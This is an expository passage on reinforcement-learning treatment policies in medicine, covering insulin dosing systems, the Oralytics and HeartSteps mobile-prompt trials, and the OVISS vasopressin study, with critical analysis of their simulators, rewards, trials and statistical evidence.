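$G_p$ is the amount of glucose in the blood, $X^L$ is the delayed effect of insulin on the liver, and $X^H$ is the delayed effect of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A virtual patient is a list of values for constants such as $k_{p3}$, which sets how strongly insulin reduces the liver's glucose production. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. For the 2008 version, the developers had reliable data on how these constants vary between people only for adults without diabetes. They kept that variation for the virtual patients and shifted the averages, for instance by assuming that children are more sensitive to insulin.

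In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop controllers, which set an insulin pump's rate from a sensor's readings. The University of Virginia announced that its researchers could use simulations instead of animal trials before testing an artificial pancreas in people, which cut the development time from several years to six months. Good results in simulation only allow a developer to begin human trials, which are still required.

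The FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator for single-meal simulations only. The constants in the equation do not change over time, so a virtual patient who eats the same meal at breakfast and dinner has the same glucose curve both times. Dalla Man and colleagues warn that simulations of several meals "would not be realistic" for this reason.

A policy that treats all meals alike could give too much insulin at some of them. Suppose a patient needs 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate at breakfast and 1 unit per 15 g at dinner, so the right doses for 60 g meals are 6 and 4 units. The policy might settle on 5 units for both, one too few at breakfast and one too many at dinner. By a rule of thumb that the developers also use, each unit lowers glucose by 1,700 mg/dL divided by the total daily dose. The average virtual adult takes about 42 units a day, so one unit lowers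 glucose by about 2.2 mmol/L. The extra unit at dinner would leave the patient at about 4.5 mmol/L instead of an intended 6.7. If the meal were twice as large, the error would be two units and the patient would end near 2.2 mmol/L, which is dangerously low.

*UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) added insulin sensitivity that varies within the day and the rise in glucose before dawn. This made the simulator valid for a day, but not for a week-long hospital stay or months of ordinary life. It also leaves out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Researchers who need longer simulations add the missing variation themselves. In *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas*, insulin sensitivity varies by up to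 5% from day to day, and a healthy virtual patient has a 5% chance of an illness that lasts up to five days. These illnesses are invented, so a controller that copes with them may not cope with real ones.

A simulator with such gaps can still show that a method is bad, as it did with the insulin policies trained on binned records. Good results in the simulator are much weaker evidence that a policy will work on a ward, and the simulator provides no direct evidence about type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly.

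### A patient model learned from records

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system built by learning a simulator from hospital records and training a policy inside it. The records cover 12,981 patients and 119,941 days of treatment in endocrinology departments in Shanghai between 2013 and 2021. The team divided each day into seven periods, one before and one after each meal and one at bedtime. These periods follow the ward's routine of measuring glucose and injecting insulin around meals, so they probably scramble the order of events less than four-hour windows do.

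The patient model consists of three neural networks. The first turns the patient's record so far into a state, a list of 256 numbers. The second takes the state and an insulin dose and produces the next state and a reward. The reward runs from 1 for ideal glucose to −1, and every reading below 3.9 mmol/L scores −1. The third predicts the patient's glucose from the state, and whether it is in the target range. Training penalises wrong predictions and inconsistency between simulated states and those computed from the record. For example, simulating seven periods from Monday night's state should give the same state that the first network computes from the actual record on Tuesday night.

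The second network is the same for every period, so the model is time-homogeneous. But the state summarises the patient's history, so it can include the time of day and the patient's response to earlier doses.

The model's day-ahead glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L for patients it had not seen, and by 2.28 mmol/L on an external test set. That is a large error for choosing doses, because a patient with a predicted glucose of 6 mmol/L could easily be at 3.9. Hidden confounding could also make insulin look less effective than it is, since doctors give larger doses to patients whose glucose is hard to control. A policy trained only inside the model would then recommend too much insulin.

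### Keeping the policy close to the doctors

The policy chooses a dose between 1 and 40 units, and its training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{records}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{doctors}}.$$

The first term has the form $-\sum_t R_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $R_t$ is the discounted reward that followed the recorded dose $a_t$. Minimising it makes the policy favour doses that led to good glucose levels over those that led to bad ones. The second term does the same for doses the policy tries in the patient model, so the policy can discover doses that doctors did not give. The third grows with the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's. With $\varepsilon_2$ set to 1, this term limits the harm from errors in the patient model, but also how far the policy can improve on the doctors.

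For each recommendation, the system plans a whole day. It simulates seven periods ahead, keeps the ten most promising dose sequences at each step, and picks the best.

On past records, the system's recommended doses differed from the doctors' by 1.1 units on average. A system trained to copy doctors should agree with them, and one that agreed perfectly would improve nothing, so this result is weaker evidence of good dosing than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their comparison with an independent reference is more informative. Three endocrinologists with at least 15 years of experience agreed on 226 doses for 40 patients, and the team measured how far the doses chosen by the system and by 15 other physicians were from that reference.

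| Source of the dose | Average difference from the panel |
|---|---|
| Senior physicians (8–20 years of experience) | 0.95 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
| Junior physicians (1–3 years) | 1.46 units |

At another hospital, a panel compared the system's plans with the treating doctors' plans without knowing which was which. The panel preferred the system's plan in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when it repeated the exercise at least two weeks later. These results are expert opinions, and no patient received the system's doses.

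### Sixteen patients

In 2022 the team used RL-DITR to treat 16 inpatients for up to five days. A doctor checked the recommendations twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. The trial had a single arm, so there was no comparison group.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (finger-prick) | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L (sensor) | 61.4% | 85.5% |
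| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, which the team defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help.

The trial shows that the system can run on a ward and that doctors will use it. Nothing went badly wrong in the 16 patients, but this is only mild reassurance about rare harms. If 17% of patients treated this way suffered severe hypoglycaemia, a trial of 16 would still have no cases about one time in 20.

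The trial does not show that the system caused the improvement. The patients also had standard meals and close monitoring, and people admitted to hospital for high glucose tend to improve under any competent care. In their sample size calculation, Wang and colleagues assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower average glucose from 11 mmol/L by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall seen in the trial.

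Patient selection also excluded most causes of changing insulin needs. The training records exclude patients on glucocorticoids, which raise glucose, and come from a department whose patients had no acute illness or surgery. The trial excluded patients with planned surgery.

### A randomised comparison

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what appears to be RL-DITR or a close relative. The lead hospital and several researchers are the same, and the account of the tool's earlier testing matches RL-DITR's. The trial enrolled patients between October 2021 and September 2022, so it overlapped with the 16-patient trial, although its results came out later.

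The team randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to insulin doses either from the system, confirmed by a doctor, or from senior endocrinologists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The trial was designed to test whether the system was no more than 6 percentage points worse, or about an hour and a half a day. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system met this criterion, but the trial does not show that it is better than the endocrinologists. Patients spent 3.3% of the time slightly below the range with the system and 3.1% with the endocrinologists, and no patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

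This is much stronger evidence than the single-arm trial, and senior specialists are a demanding comparison. But doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial provides little evidence of whether they would catch a bad one. It also excluded patients with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease. Another trial is due to enrol 140 patients on general wards, and Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* listed it as recruiting in August 2025.

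Few systems have got even this far. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to July 2026 for *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* and found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, five of them in type 1 diabetes. The trials were generally small and short, and one had only six participants. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed tested a policy in a prospective trial on people.

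### The first day after heart surgery

Heart surgery causes the kind of rapid change that the Shanghai trials left out. Glucose rises too high in 60–80% of patients with diabetes and in more than half of those without it. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed a policy called GLUCOSE for the first 24 hours after surgery, when patients are in intensive care. They trained it on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on another 920 from that database and 649 from other American hospitals. They excluded 4,838 patients from those other hospitals because their drug records were ambiguous.

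The policy sets an hourly insulin dose of up to 10 units. Its state has more than 70 features, including the last four hours of glucose readings and the ratio of recent glucose changes to insulin doses, which shows how the patient is responding. Time on a ventilator was among the most influential features and may roughly indicate how far along the recovery is. The discount factor is 0.67 per hour, so the policy is optimized mainly for outcomes in about the next three hours.

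An ordinary learner estimates the average reward after each dose, while a distributional one estimates the whole range of possible rewards. The difference can matter for safety because doses with the same average reward can carry different risks. In GLUCOSE, the best glucose range earns 0.2 points and hypoglycaemia loses 1 point. A dose that reaches the best range in 90% of patients and causes hypoglycaemia in the other 10% therefore averages 0.08 points, the same as a dose that always earns 0.08. Estimating the distribution makes a policy more cautious only if the policy uses it to choose doses, for example by maximising the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Desman and colleagues describe no such rule. For caution, they rely on a pessimistic learning method, a cap on the dose and a small penalty that grows with the square of the dose.

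GLUCOSE scored 0.0 on fitted Q-evaluation in the MIMIC-IV test, and the clinicians scored −1.29. Staying in the best range throughout would earn about 0.6. In the other hospitals, GLUCOSE scored −0.63 and the clinicians −1.02. This second comparison is fairer because the team had trained 200 versions of GLUCOSE and picked the one that did best on the MIMIC-IV test patients.

Even the smaller gap is doubtful. The reward is highest for glucose between 7.8 and 10 mmol/L and drops steeply on either side. A glucose of 5.6, which is normal in a healthy person and which the team elsewhere counts as good control, scores −0.49, lower than the −0.40 for 11.1, which is too high. Accordingly, the policy gave less insulin than the clinicians whenever glucose was below 10. Part of its advantage may come from scoring clinicians against a target they were not aiming for. The records are also grouped into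 hourly bins, and fitted Q-evaluation may have missed the resulting damage, as it did in the simulated insulin trial.

The team also asked two senior endocrinologists to set ideal doses for 20 patients using the full records, including later glucose levels. GLUCOSE used only the information available at each hour. In the MIMIC-IV patients, its doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the treating doctors. In patients from the other hospitals, the average differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units. Senior intensive care doctors who also had the full records came slightly closer than GLUCOSE in both groups, but not significantly so.

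All of this evidence is retrospective, and no patient in the study received a dose chosen by the policy. Desman and colleagues want hospitals to first compare the policy's recommendations with current practice without acting on them, and then test it in a prospective trial.

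## Phone-based interventions that learn during the trial

The developers of the insulin systems trained their policies on old records and stopped changing them before treating anyone. An app can keep learning while people use it, an approach called online reinforcement learning. The app can try different options on its users because an unhelpful reminder to walk or brush one's teeth does little harm. The harm builds up slowly, as people who get too many reminders start to ignore them or delete the app.

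Susan Murphy, whose 2003 paper set out the theory of optimal regimes, has worked with others on two such apps. HeartSteps encourages people to walk, and Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth.

### Walking suggestions that wear off

In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld an activity suggestion suited to the person's situation. This is a micro-randomised trial, which randomises every person at every decision point. Each participant had up to 210 randomised decisions, whereas a child in the ADHD trial usually had one or two.

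The outcome was the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. According to the team's 2019 report, a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to a typical 253 (p = 0.06). Suggestions added 167 steps at the start of the trial, but the effect shrank over the following weeks. A policy learned from the first few days would have greatly overestimated the effect of later suggestions.

Such a decline has at least two possible causes. People may get used to suggestions because they receive so many, in which case a pause could restore the effect. Or the app may no longer be new to them, in which case a pause would not help. A policy can deal with the first problem if its state includes the number of recent suggestions, as it did in the next version of HeartSteps, which used a learning algorithm. To deal with the second, the state must include the time since the start of the trial.

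### How Oralytics decides

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Oralytics trial. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each used the app for 70 days, along with an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. The algorithm decided every morning and evening whether to send a prompt, or 140 times per person. Some prompts offered a chance to win a gift for the participant or a charity, and others contained a question or feedback on brushing.

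The state has four variables: the time of day, the person's average brushing over the past week, the share of the past week's decision points that brought a prompt, and whether the person opened the app the day before. The algorithm predicts the reward $R$ with a linear model:

$$R = f(s)^\top \alpha_0 + \pi f(s)^\top \alpha_1 + (A - \pi) f(s)^\top \beta + \epsilon.$$

Here $f(s)$ lists the state variables and a constant, $A$ is 1 if the algorithm sends a prompt and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the probability of sending one. The advantage of sending a prompt over not sending one is $f(s)^\top\beta$. Because $A - \pi$ averages zero in every state, an error in the model of ordinary brushing does not bias the estimate of $\beta$. This is useful if people brush less as the new toothbrush loses its appeal, whether or not they get prompts.

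The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for $\beta$ that reflects its uncertainty. A standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a value $\tilde\beta$ from this distribution and sends a prompt if the advantage comes out positive. But if prompts make no difference, the probability of a positive draw never settles, however much data arrives, so two identical trials could end with quite different policies. Oralytics instead sets

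$$\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\beta}\big[\rho\big(f(s)^\top \tilde\beta\big)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. When prompts make no difference, $\pi$ then settles at a fixed value.

Every Sunday the algorithm used all the data so far to update a single model shared by all participants. Trella and colleagues had expected 140 noisy decisions per person to be too few for individual models. When they reran the trial in a simulator fitted to its data, the shared model produced an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing and individual models 69.4, a difference too small to matter for dental health.

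Pooling also has a drawback that this comparison may not show. About five people joined every two weeks, so an update combined data from people in their first week with data from others in their tenth, and the state does not include time in the trial. If prompts become less effective over time, the shared model averages early and late effects, as the pooled table did in the two-drug example. The state does include the share of recent prompts, but this captures only the part of the decline that depends on how many prompts a person has had.

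### Charging a prompt for the burden it causes

The Oralytics algorithm is a contextual bandit, so it chooses the action with the best immediate reward and ignores that action's effect on later states. This approach needs much less data than a full MDP but would lead to too many prompts.

Suppose a prompt makes a person brush for $20 - 25x$ seconds longer, where $x$ is the share of the past week's decision points that brought a prompt. The bandit sends a prompt whenever this effect is positive, so the share climbs to about 0.8, where prompts do almost nothing. The best constant rate is 40%, at which each prompt adds 10 seconds, or an average of 4 seconds per decision point. If the reward subtracts 10 seconds for each prompt, the bandit sends one only while $20 - 25x$ is above 10, so it settles at 40%. This penalty equals the total amount by which each prompt weakens later ones at that rate.

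Oralytics puts a charge of this kind into the reward. If $Q$ is the quality of brushing, measured in seconds, the reward is $R = Q - C$, where $C$ is zero without a prompt and otherwise

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B > b]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A > a_1] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A > a_2].$$

$\bar B$ is recent brushing, $\bar A$ is the share of recent prompts, and each indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first penalty applies to people who already brush well and have had many prompts, while the second depends only on the number of prompts.

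The algorithm's reward includes penalties for sending prompts, but the designers had little evidence for how large to make them. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), they had data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days, but that study sent no prompts, so it could show how people brush their teeth but not how quickly they tire of reminders. If the penalty is too low, the algorithm wears people out, and if it is too high, they miss useful prompts. The weekly updates do not correct a badly chosen penalty, because it is part of the reward that the algorithm is designed to maximise.

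### Why the probability stays between 0.2 and 0.8

Over 140 decision points, these limits guarantee an average of at least 28 prompts and 28 occasions without one. An algorithm that stopped sending evening prompts after poor results in the first two weeks would never collect the data needed to show that stopping was a mistake, or that people had since become more receptive.

The limits also ensure that both actions are tried often enough for the analysis after the trial. Because each action has a probability of at least 0.2, no single decision gets a weight above 5 in importance sampling. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) justifies the limits by both continued learning and the statistical power needed to answer the trial's questions. However, the algorithm still sends a prompt a fifth of the time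 when its estimates indicate that the prompt is probably useless or annoying. That is acceptable for toothbrushing prompts, but it would not be for a drug dose known to be dangerous.

### What the algorithm learned

Random variation alone can make an algorithm appear to have learned something. To test for this, Trella and colleagues chose 16 states and, for each, simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that state. They compared the estimated advantage of prompting in the real trial with the estimates from the simulations.

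The evidence held up for some states. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when a person had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning when a person had brushed well, received more prompts and opened the app. In a third state, the estimated advantage rose steadily during the trial, but the simulations in which prompts had no effect produced similar curves. With 16 states compared by graph, one or two findings may still be due to chance.

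These results describe the algorithm's estimates and do not show whether it improved anyone's brushing. Trella and colleagues left the trial's main question, how a prompt affects brushing, to a separate analysis whose results do not seem to be public yet.

### Prompts that came after the brushing

The trial asked people for their usual brushing times at the start and scheduled prompts accordingly for all 70 days. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that this often failed. They studied 69 participants and looked at half-days in which a person both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of these, the brushing came first. Some people's routines had drifted during the trial, some had reported the wrong times from the start, and others had no regular routine. (Gullapalli and colleagues write that prompts went out at the reported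 times, whereas Trella and colleagues say that they went out up to an hour earlier.)

The records pair late prompts with brushing that had already happened, which those prompts could not have affected. Binning insulin records reverses cause and effect in the same way. Because the trial randomised the prompts, this mismatch makes their effect look smaller instead of creating a false one. If only timely prompts work, the average effect in these half-days falls to 52% of its true size, and detecting it takes about 3.6 times as much data.

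The proposed remedy predicts each person's next brushing time from their earlier ones, with a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and schedules the prompt at $\hat\mu - \alpha\hat\sigma$. Less predictable people therefore get the prompt further ahead of their predicted time, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much further. In the old data, people brushed within three hours after the scheduled time in 52% of cases with this method and 43% with the reported times. An ongoing second trial uses the method, and among the first 20 people to finish, the corresponding figures were 59% and 49%.

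The second comparison may favour the new method, because the app sent prompts at the predicted times and a prompt can itself cause someone to brush. But the old data had the opposite bias and showed a similar gain. The method did worse than the reported times for a person with a very irregular routine. None of these figures shows that better timing leads to better brushing.

### A fixed protocol and a changing policy

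US funding rules require researchers to register a trial before it starts. If they adjusted the algorithm whenever it seemed to be going wrong, nobody could say afterwards what the trial had tested. The Oralytics team therefore fixed the state, reward, model and weekly update in advance, and let only the resulting policy change. They chose among designs by testing them in a simulator, as *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) describes, and then ran a small pilot.

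Monitoring sorts problems by severity. A red problem endangers participants or the trial's data, such as by sending someone far too many prompts. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or personalising. A green problem only needs documenting so that analysts can account for it later. For yellow problems, the team had prepared fallbacks that needed no decision at the time. Each morning the algorithm produced a schedule for all of a person's remaining days, and the app stored it in case it could not get a new one.

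| Fault in the Oralytics trial | Dates | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server went down | 16–17 November and 24–25 January | 23 and 24 | App used the last stored schedule |
| Algorithm could not read its database | 30 October, 17 November and 21 February | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts sent with probability 0.5 |
| Data on app use missing | 25–30 November and 15–16 December | 1 each time | Data stored but left out of the updates |

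The automatic checks missed some problems. Early in the trial, staff noticed on a dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the software that passed its schedules to the phones sent some people blank ones because it did not wait long enough. A separate engineering error made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also reports on MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use. On its first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but did not update the algorithm's participant list, so one participant received the decision meant for another. The team fixed this within a day. The mistake was harmless with prompts, but in an insulin system it would give one patient another patient's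 dose.

### Testing whether the dynamics have changed

This kind of monitoring detects broken software but not a person who has stopped responding. To detect the latter, an analyst can use a change-point test, which checks whether one model fits a whole stretch of data or the dynamics changed partway through.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning*, build such a test into a method for data in which dynamics differ both over time and between people. Suppose $T$ is the present and the analyst wants to know if the last $\tau$ time points are alike. For each possible change point $u$, the test compares two models with one:

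$$\text{LR}(u) = \hat\ell_{[T-\tau,\,u)} + \hat\ell_{[u,\,T]} - \hat\ell_{[T-\tau,\,T]}.$$

Each $\hat\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model for that period, which measures how well the model explains the data. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the test needs a threshold for the largest $\text{LR}(u)$. Hu and colleagues set this threshold by simulating 2,000 datasets without a change and taking the value that the largest $\text{LR}(u)$ exceeds in only 1% of them. They then lengthen the period step by step until the test finds a change, and keep the longest period in which it found none. The same test could be used to look for drift in hospital records.

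Finding the period solves only part of the problem, as one of their simulations shows. The simulation follows two groups of 25 people over 50 time points. The coefficient that determines how the treatment changes a person's state switches from −0.5 to 0.5 at time 35 in the first group, and from 0.5 to −0.5 at time 15 in the second.

| Data used for the first group | Estimated coefficient (truth now: 0.5) |
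|---|---|
| First group, all times | about −0.2 |
| Both groups, after time 35 | about 0 |
| First group, after time 35 | about 0.5 |

Using old data gives the estimated treatment effect the wrong sign, and combining the groups makes the treatment appear to do nothing. The method therefore alternates between sorting people into groups whose recent data follow similar dynamics and finding the latest change point for each group. It repeats this for different numbers of groups and starting points, and keeps the result that fits best after a penalty for each extra group. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn a policy for each group from the data after that group's latest change point.

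Testing people as a group makes smaller changes detectable. With 50 people, the smallest detectable change is roughly one-seventh the size it is with one. But a group's usable data starts at the most recent change in any member, so if one person changed last week, months of data from the others can become unusable.

In simulations with repeated changes, the resulting policies did about as well as policies given the true groups and change points. Policies that did not account for changes over time, differences between people, or both did significantly worse, except in one simulation where the dynamics differed but the best action was the same. There, pooling all the data worked best.

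Hu and colleagues simulated records for three groups of 50 interns over 26 weeks, based on the Intern Health Study, in which an app sends first-year doctors messages about activity, sleep and mood. In their abstract, they call this a real data application, although the records are simulated. When the changes in the messages' effect were large, the method found the groups and change points almost perfectly in most runs. When the changes were small, the estimated length of the stable period was off by about 20%, and the grouping was only a little better than halfway between random and perfect. Real apps may well be closer to the case with small changes, since even the average effect in HeartSteps was hard to distinguish from zero.

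### Analysing data that an algorithm chose to collect

The proofs for this method assume that the treatments in the data came from a fixed policy. In Oralytics, the policy changed every Sunday based on the results so far, which complicates even simple averages.

Suppose a person brushes for 70 seconds on average with or without a prompt, and single sessions have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. An algorithm sends prompts at 10 of the first 20 decision points. If those prompted sessions average more than 70 seconds, it sends prompts at 40 of the next 50 decision points, and otherwise at 10. If we average the prompted sessions within each trial, the mean of those averages over many trials is only 67.7 seconds, which makes the prompts look harmful. This happens because 40 later prompted sessions dilute an average that starts high by chance, while only 10 dilute one that starts low.

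Weighting each session by one over its probability of a prompt removes the bias. The early sessions get a weight of 2 and the later ones get 1.25 or 5, so the second batch always has a total weight of 50 and the weighted average is 70. This works only if the team saved the probabilities at the time. Trella and colleagues warn that analysts may be unable to reconstruct them after a software fault or a change in the code. For days when a fallback was running, analysts need the fallback's probability, which is one reason to document every fault.

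Because the algorithm pools data from all participants into one model, one person's brushing affects the prompts that others receive. Standard errors that treat participants as independent can therefore be too small, and analysts need formulas that account for the uncertainty in the learned policy.

The estimated effect also depends on the policy used in the trial. The planned main analysis compares sending a prompt with not sending one at a given decision point, averaged over participants' histories in the trial. Participants received prompts in about 34% of half-days. If an app sent prompts twice a day, the effect of each could be much smaller.

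Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe projects like this as a cycle of learning during a trial, analysing the data afterwards and redesigning the system for the next trial. The second Oralytics trial is much easier to analyse than the first. It sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and adapts only the timing, using a separate model for each person so that participants do not affect one another. According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the registry entry, the trial is due to enrol 230 adults and compare the app with ordinary brushing instructions. This comparison can show whether the whole package improves brushing, but the algorithm no longer learns whether a prompt is worth sending.

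## Vasopressin timing in septic shock and the steps of clinical evidence

Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. A mistake in treatment can kill within hours, so researchers cannot test treatments as freely as the Oralytics team tested prompts, and they have mostly learned policies from past records. The decision of when to start the drug vasopressin is a rare case where a policy learned from records can now be compared with a large randomised trial.

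Vasopressin is a hormone also used as a vasopressor. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and add vasopressin if blood pressure responds poorly. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). This range is based more on experience than on trials, and practice varies widely among hospitals.

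### One yes-or-no decision an hour

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that chooses each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock begins, whether to start vasopressin or wait. The policy does not set a dose or decide when to stop.

The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and held out 628 more from the same hospitals. They also applied it to 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. All patients were already on norepinephrine. The state includes 14 measurements for each hour, such as blood pressure, lactate and the time since shock began. Time since shock began was among the four most influential inputs, so the policy can give different advice at hour 3 and hour 30 for the same readings. The AI Clinician could not do this.

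| Outside database | Patients | Given vasopressin by clinicians | Rule would start vasopressin | Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min), clinicians and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 and 0.16 |
| eICU (208 hospitals) | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 and 0.35 |
| Pittsburgh (18 hospitals) | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 and 0.20 |
| All three | 10,217 | 3,186 (31%) | 8,884 (87%) | 0.37 and 0.20 |

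The rule would give vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did. The difference in timing is smaller, although press coverage emphasised earlier treatment. The median starting time was four hours after onset under the rule and five hours for clinicians, and in Boston the rule's starting time was slightly later than the doctors'.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal for intensive care doctors, sets out the reward. A death subtracts 20 points and each hour of survival adds 1. The policy gains another point if lactate falls, low blood pressure recovers or the norepinephrine dose is reduced within the next few hours, and 3 points if a standard organ-failure score improves. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 − 20). The weights are arbitrary,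 as the appraisal notes, and the study's main result depends on them.

### How the team estimated the effect on deaths

Weighted importance sampling put the rule's value 31 above the clinicians' on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In the 628 held-out patients in California, the estimate was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated the gain separately for each of the five parts of the reward, and these estimates fell between 25 and 35. The overall gain of 31 is therefore not the sum of the five, and there is no obvious way to convert it into lives saved.

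The mortality estimate comes from a regression in which each patient contributes one row per hour. The row records whether the doctor's action in that hour matched the rule's ($C_t = 1$) or not ($C_t = 0$). In its usual form, the model is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(D_t = 1)}{1 - \Pr(D_t = 1)} = \alpha_t + \beta\, C_t + \theta^\top X_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 1 if the patient dies, $\alpha_t$ lets the risk differ from hour to hour, and $X_t$ holds recorded facts such as illness severity. Each row gets a weight of one over the probability of the treatment the patient received, as in the ADHD trial, except that here the team had to estimate the probabilities. The odds ratio is $e^{\beta}$, and the team estimated it at 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) in the outside databases. If this ratio held in every hour for a group in which 40% would otherwise die, about 34% would die.

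CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes the result as a 19% reduction in the odds of death compared with usual care. But the regression compares hours when the doctor's decision matched the rule's advice with hours when it didn't, and one patient can contribute both. If the rule advises starting vasopressin at hour 4 and the doctor waits until hour 10, the patient contributes three hours of agreement, before the rule advises starting, and then six of disagreement.

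Doctors and the rule rarely agreed on when to start vasopressin. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but they started it in the same hour the rule chose for only 338 of them (14%). Since the rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients in the outside databases, at most about 4% received it in the hour the rule chose. The records hold few examples of what happens to patients when doctors follow the rule throughout. The Bottom Line adds that the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, could choose actions that doctors had never taken in a given state without being penalized, and that the team capped extreme weights without stating how many.

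The result also depended on the analysis settings. It lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1. Nobody knows which of these settings is right, so a reasonable analyst could also have found no significant effect.

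### What agreement with a policy can show

Suppose the rule advises vasopressin for 1,000 patients and the drug has no effect. For 80 of them, the family and doctors have decided against further escalation. Only 10% of these 80 get the drug, and 80% die whether or not they get it. Among the other 920, half get the drug, and 35% die either way.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
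| Doctors agreed with the rule | 8 + 460 = 468 | 6.4 + 161 = 167.4 | 35.8% |
| Doctors disagreed | 72 + 460 = 532 | 57.6 + 161 = 218.6 | 41.1% |

Even though the drug is useless, the odds ratio is 0.80, almost the same as in OVISS. Weighting would remove this difference if doctors had recorded the decision not to escalate treatment. Otherwise, the rule looks beneficial because the patients whom doctors treated fully already had better prospects.

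Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which is the strength of hidden confounding needed to explain the result away. The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 is only 1.27. Confounding by a decision to limit treatment easily exceeds both figures. The team also tested for a link that should not exist, between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, not significantly different from 1. But the main odds ratio of 0.81 is equivalent to 1.23 in the other direction, so the method can produce a ratio almost as large where no link exists.

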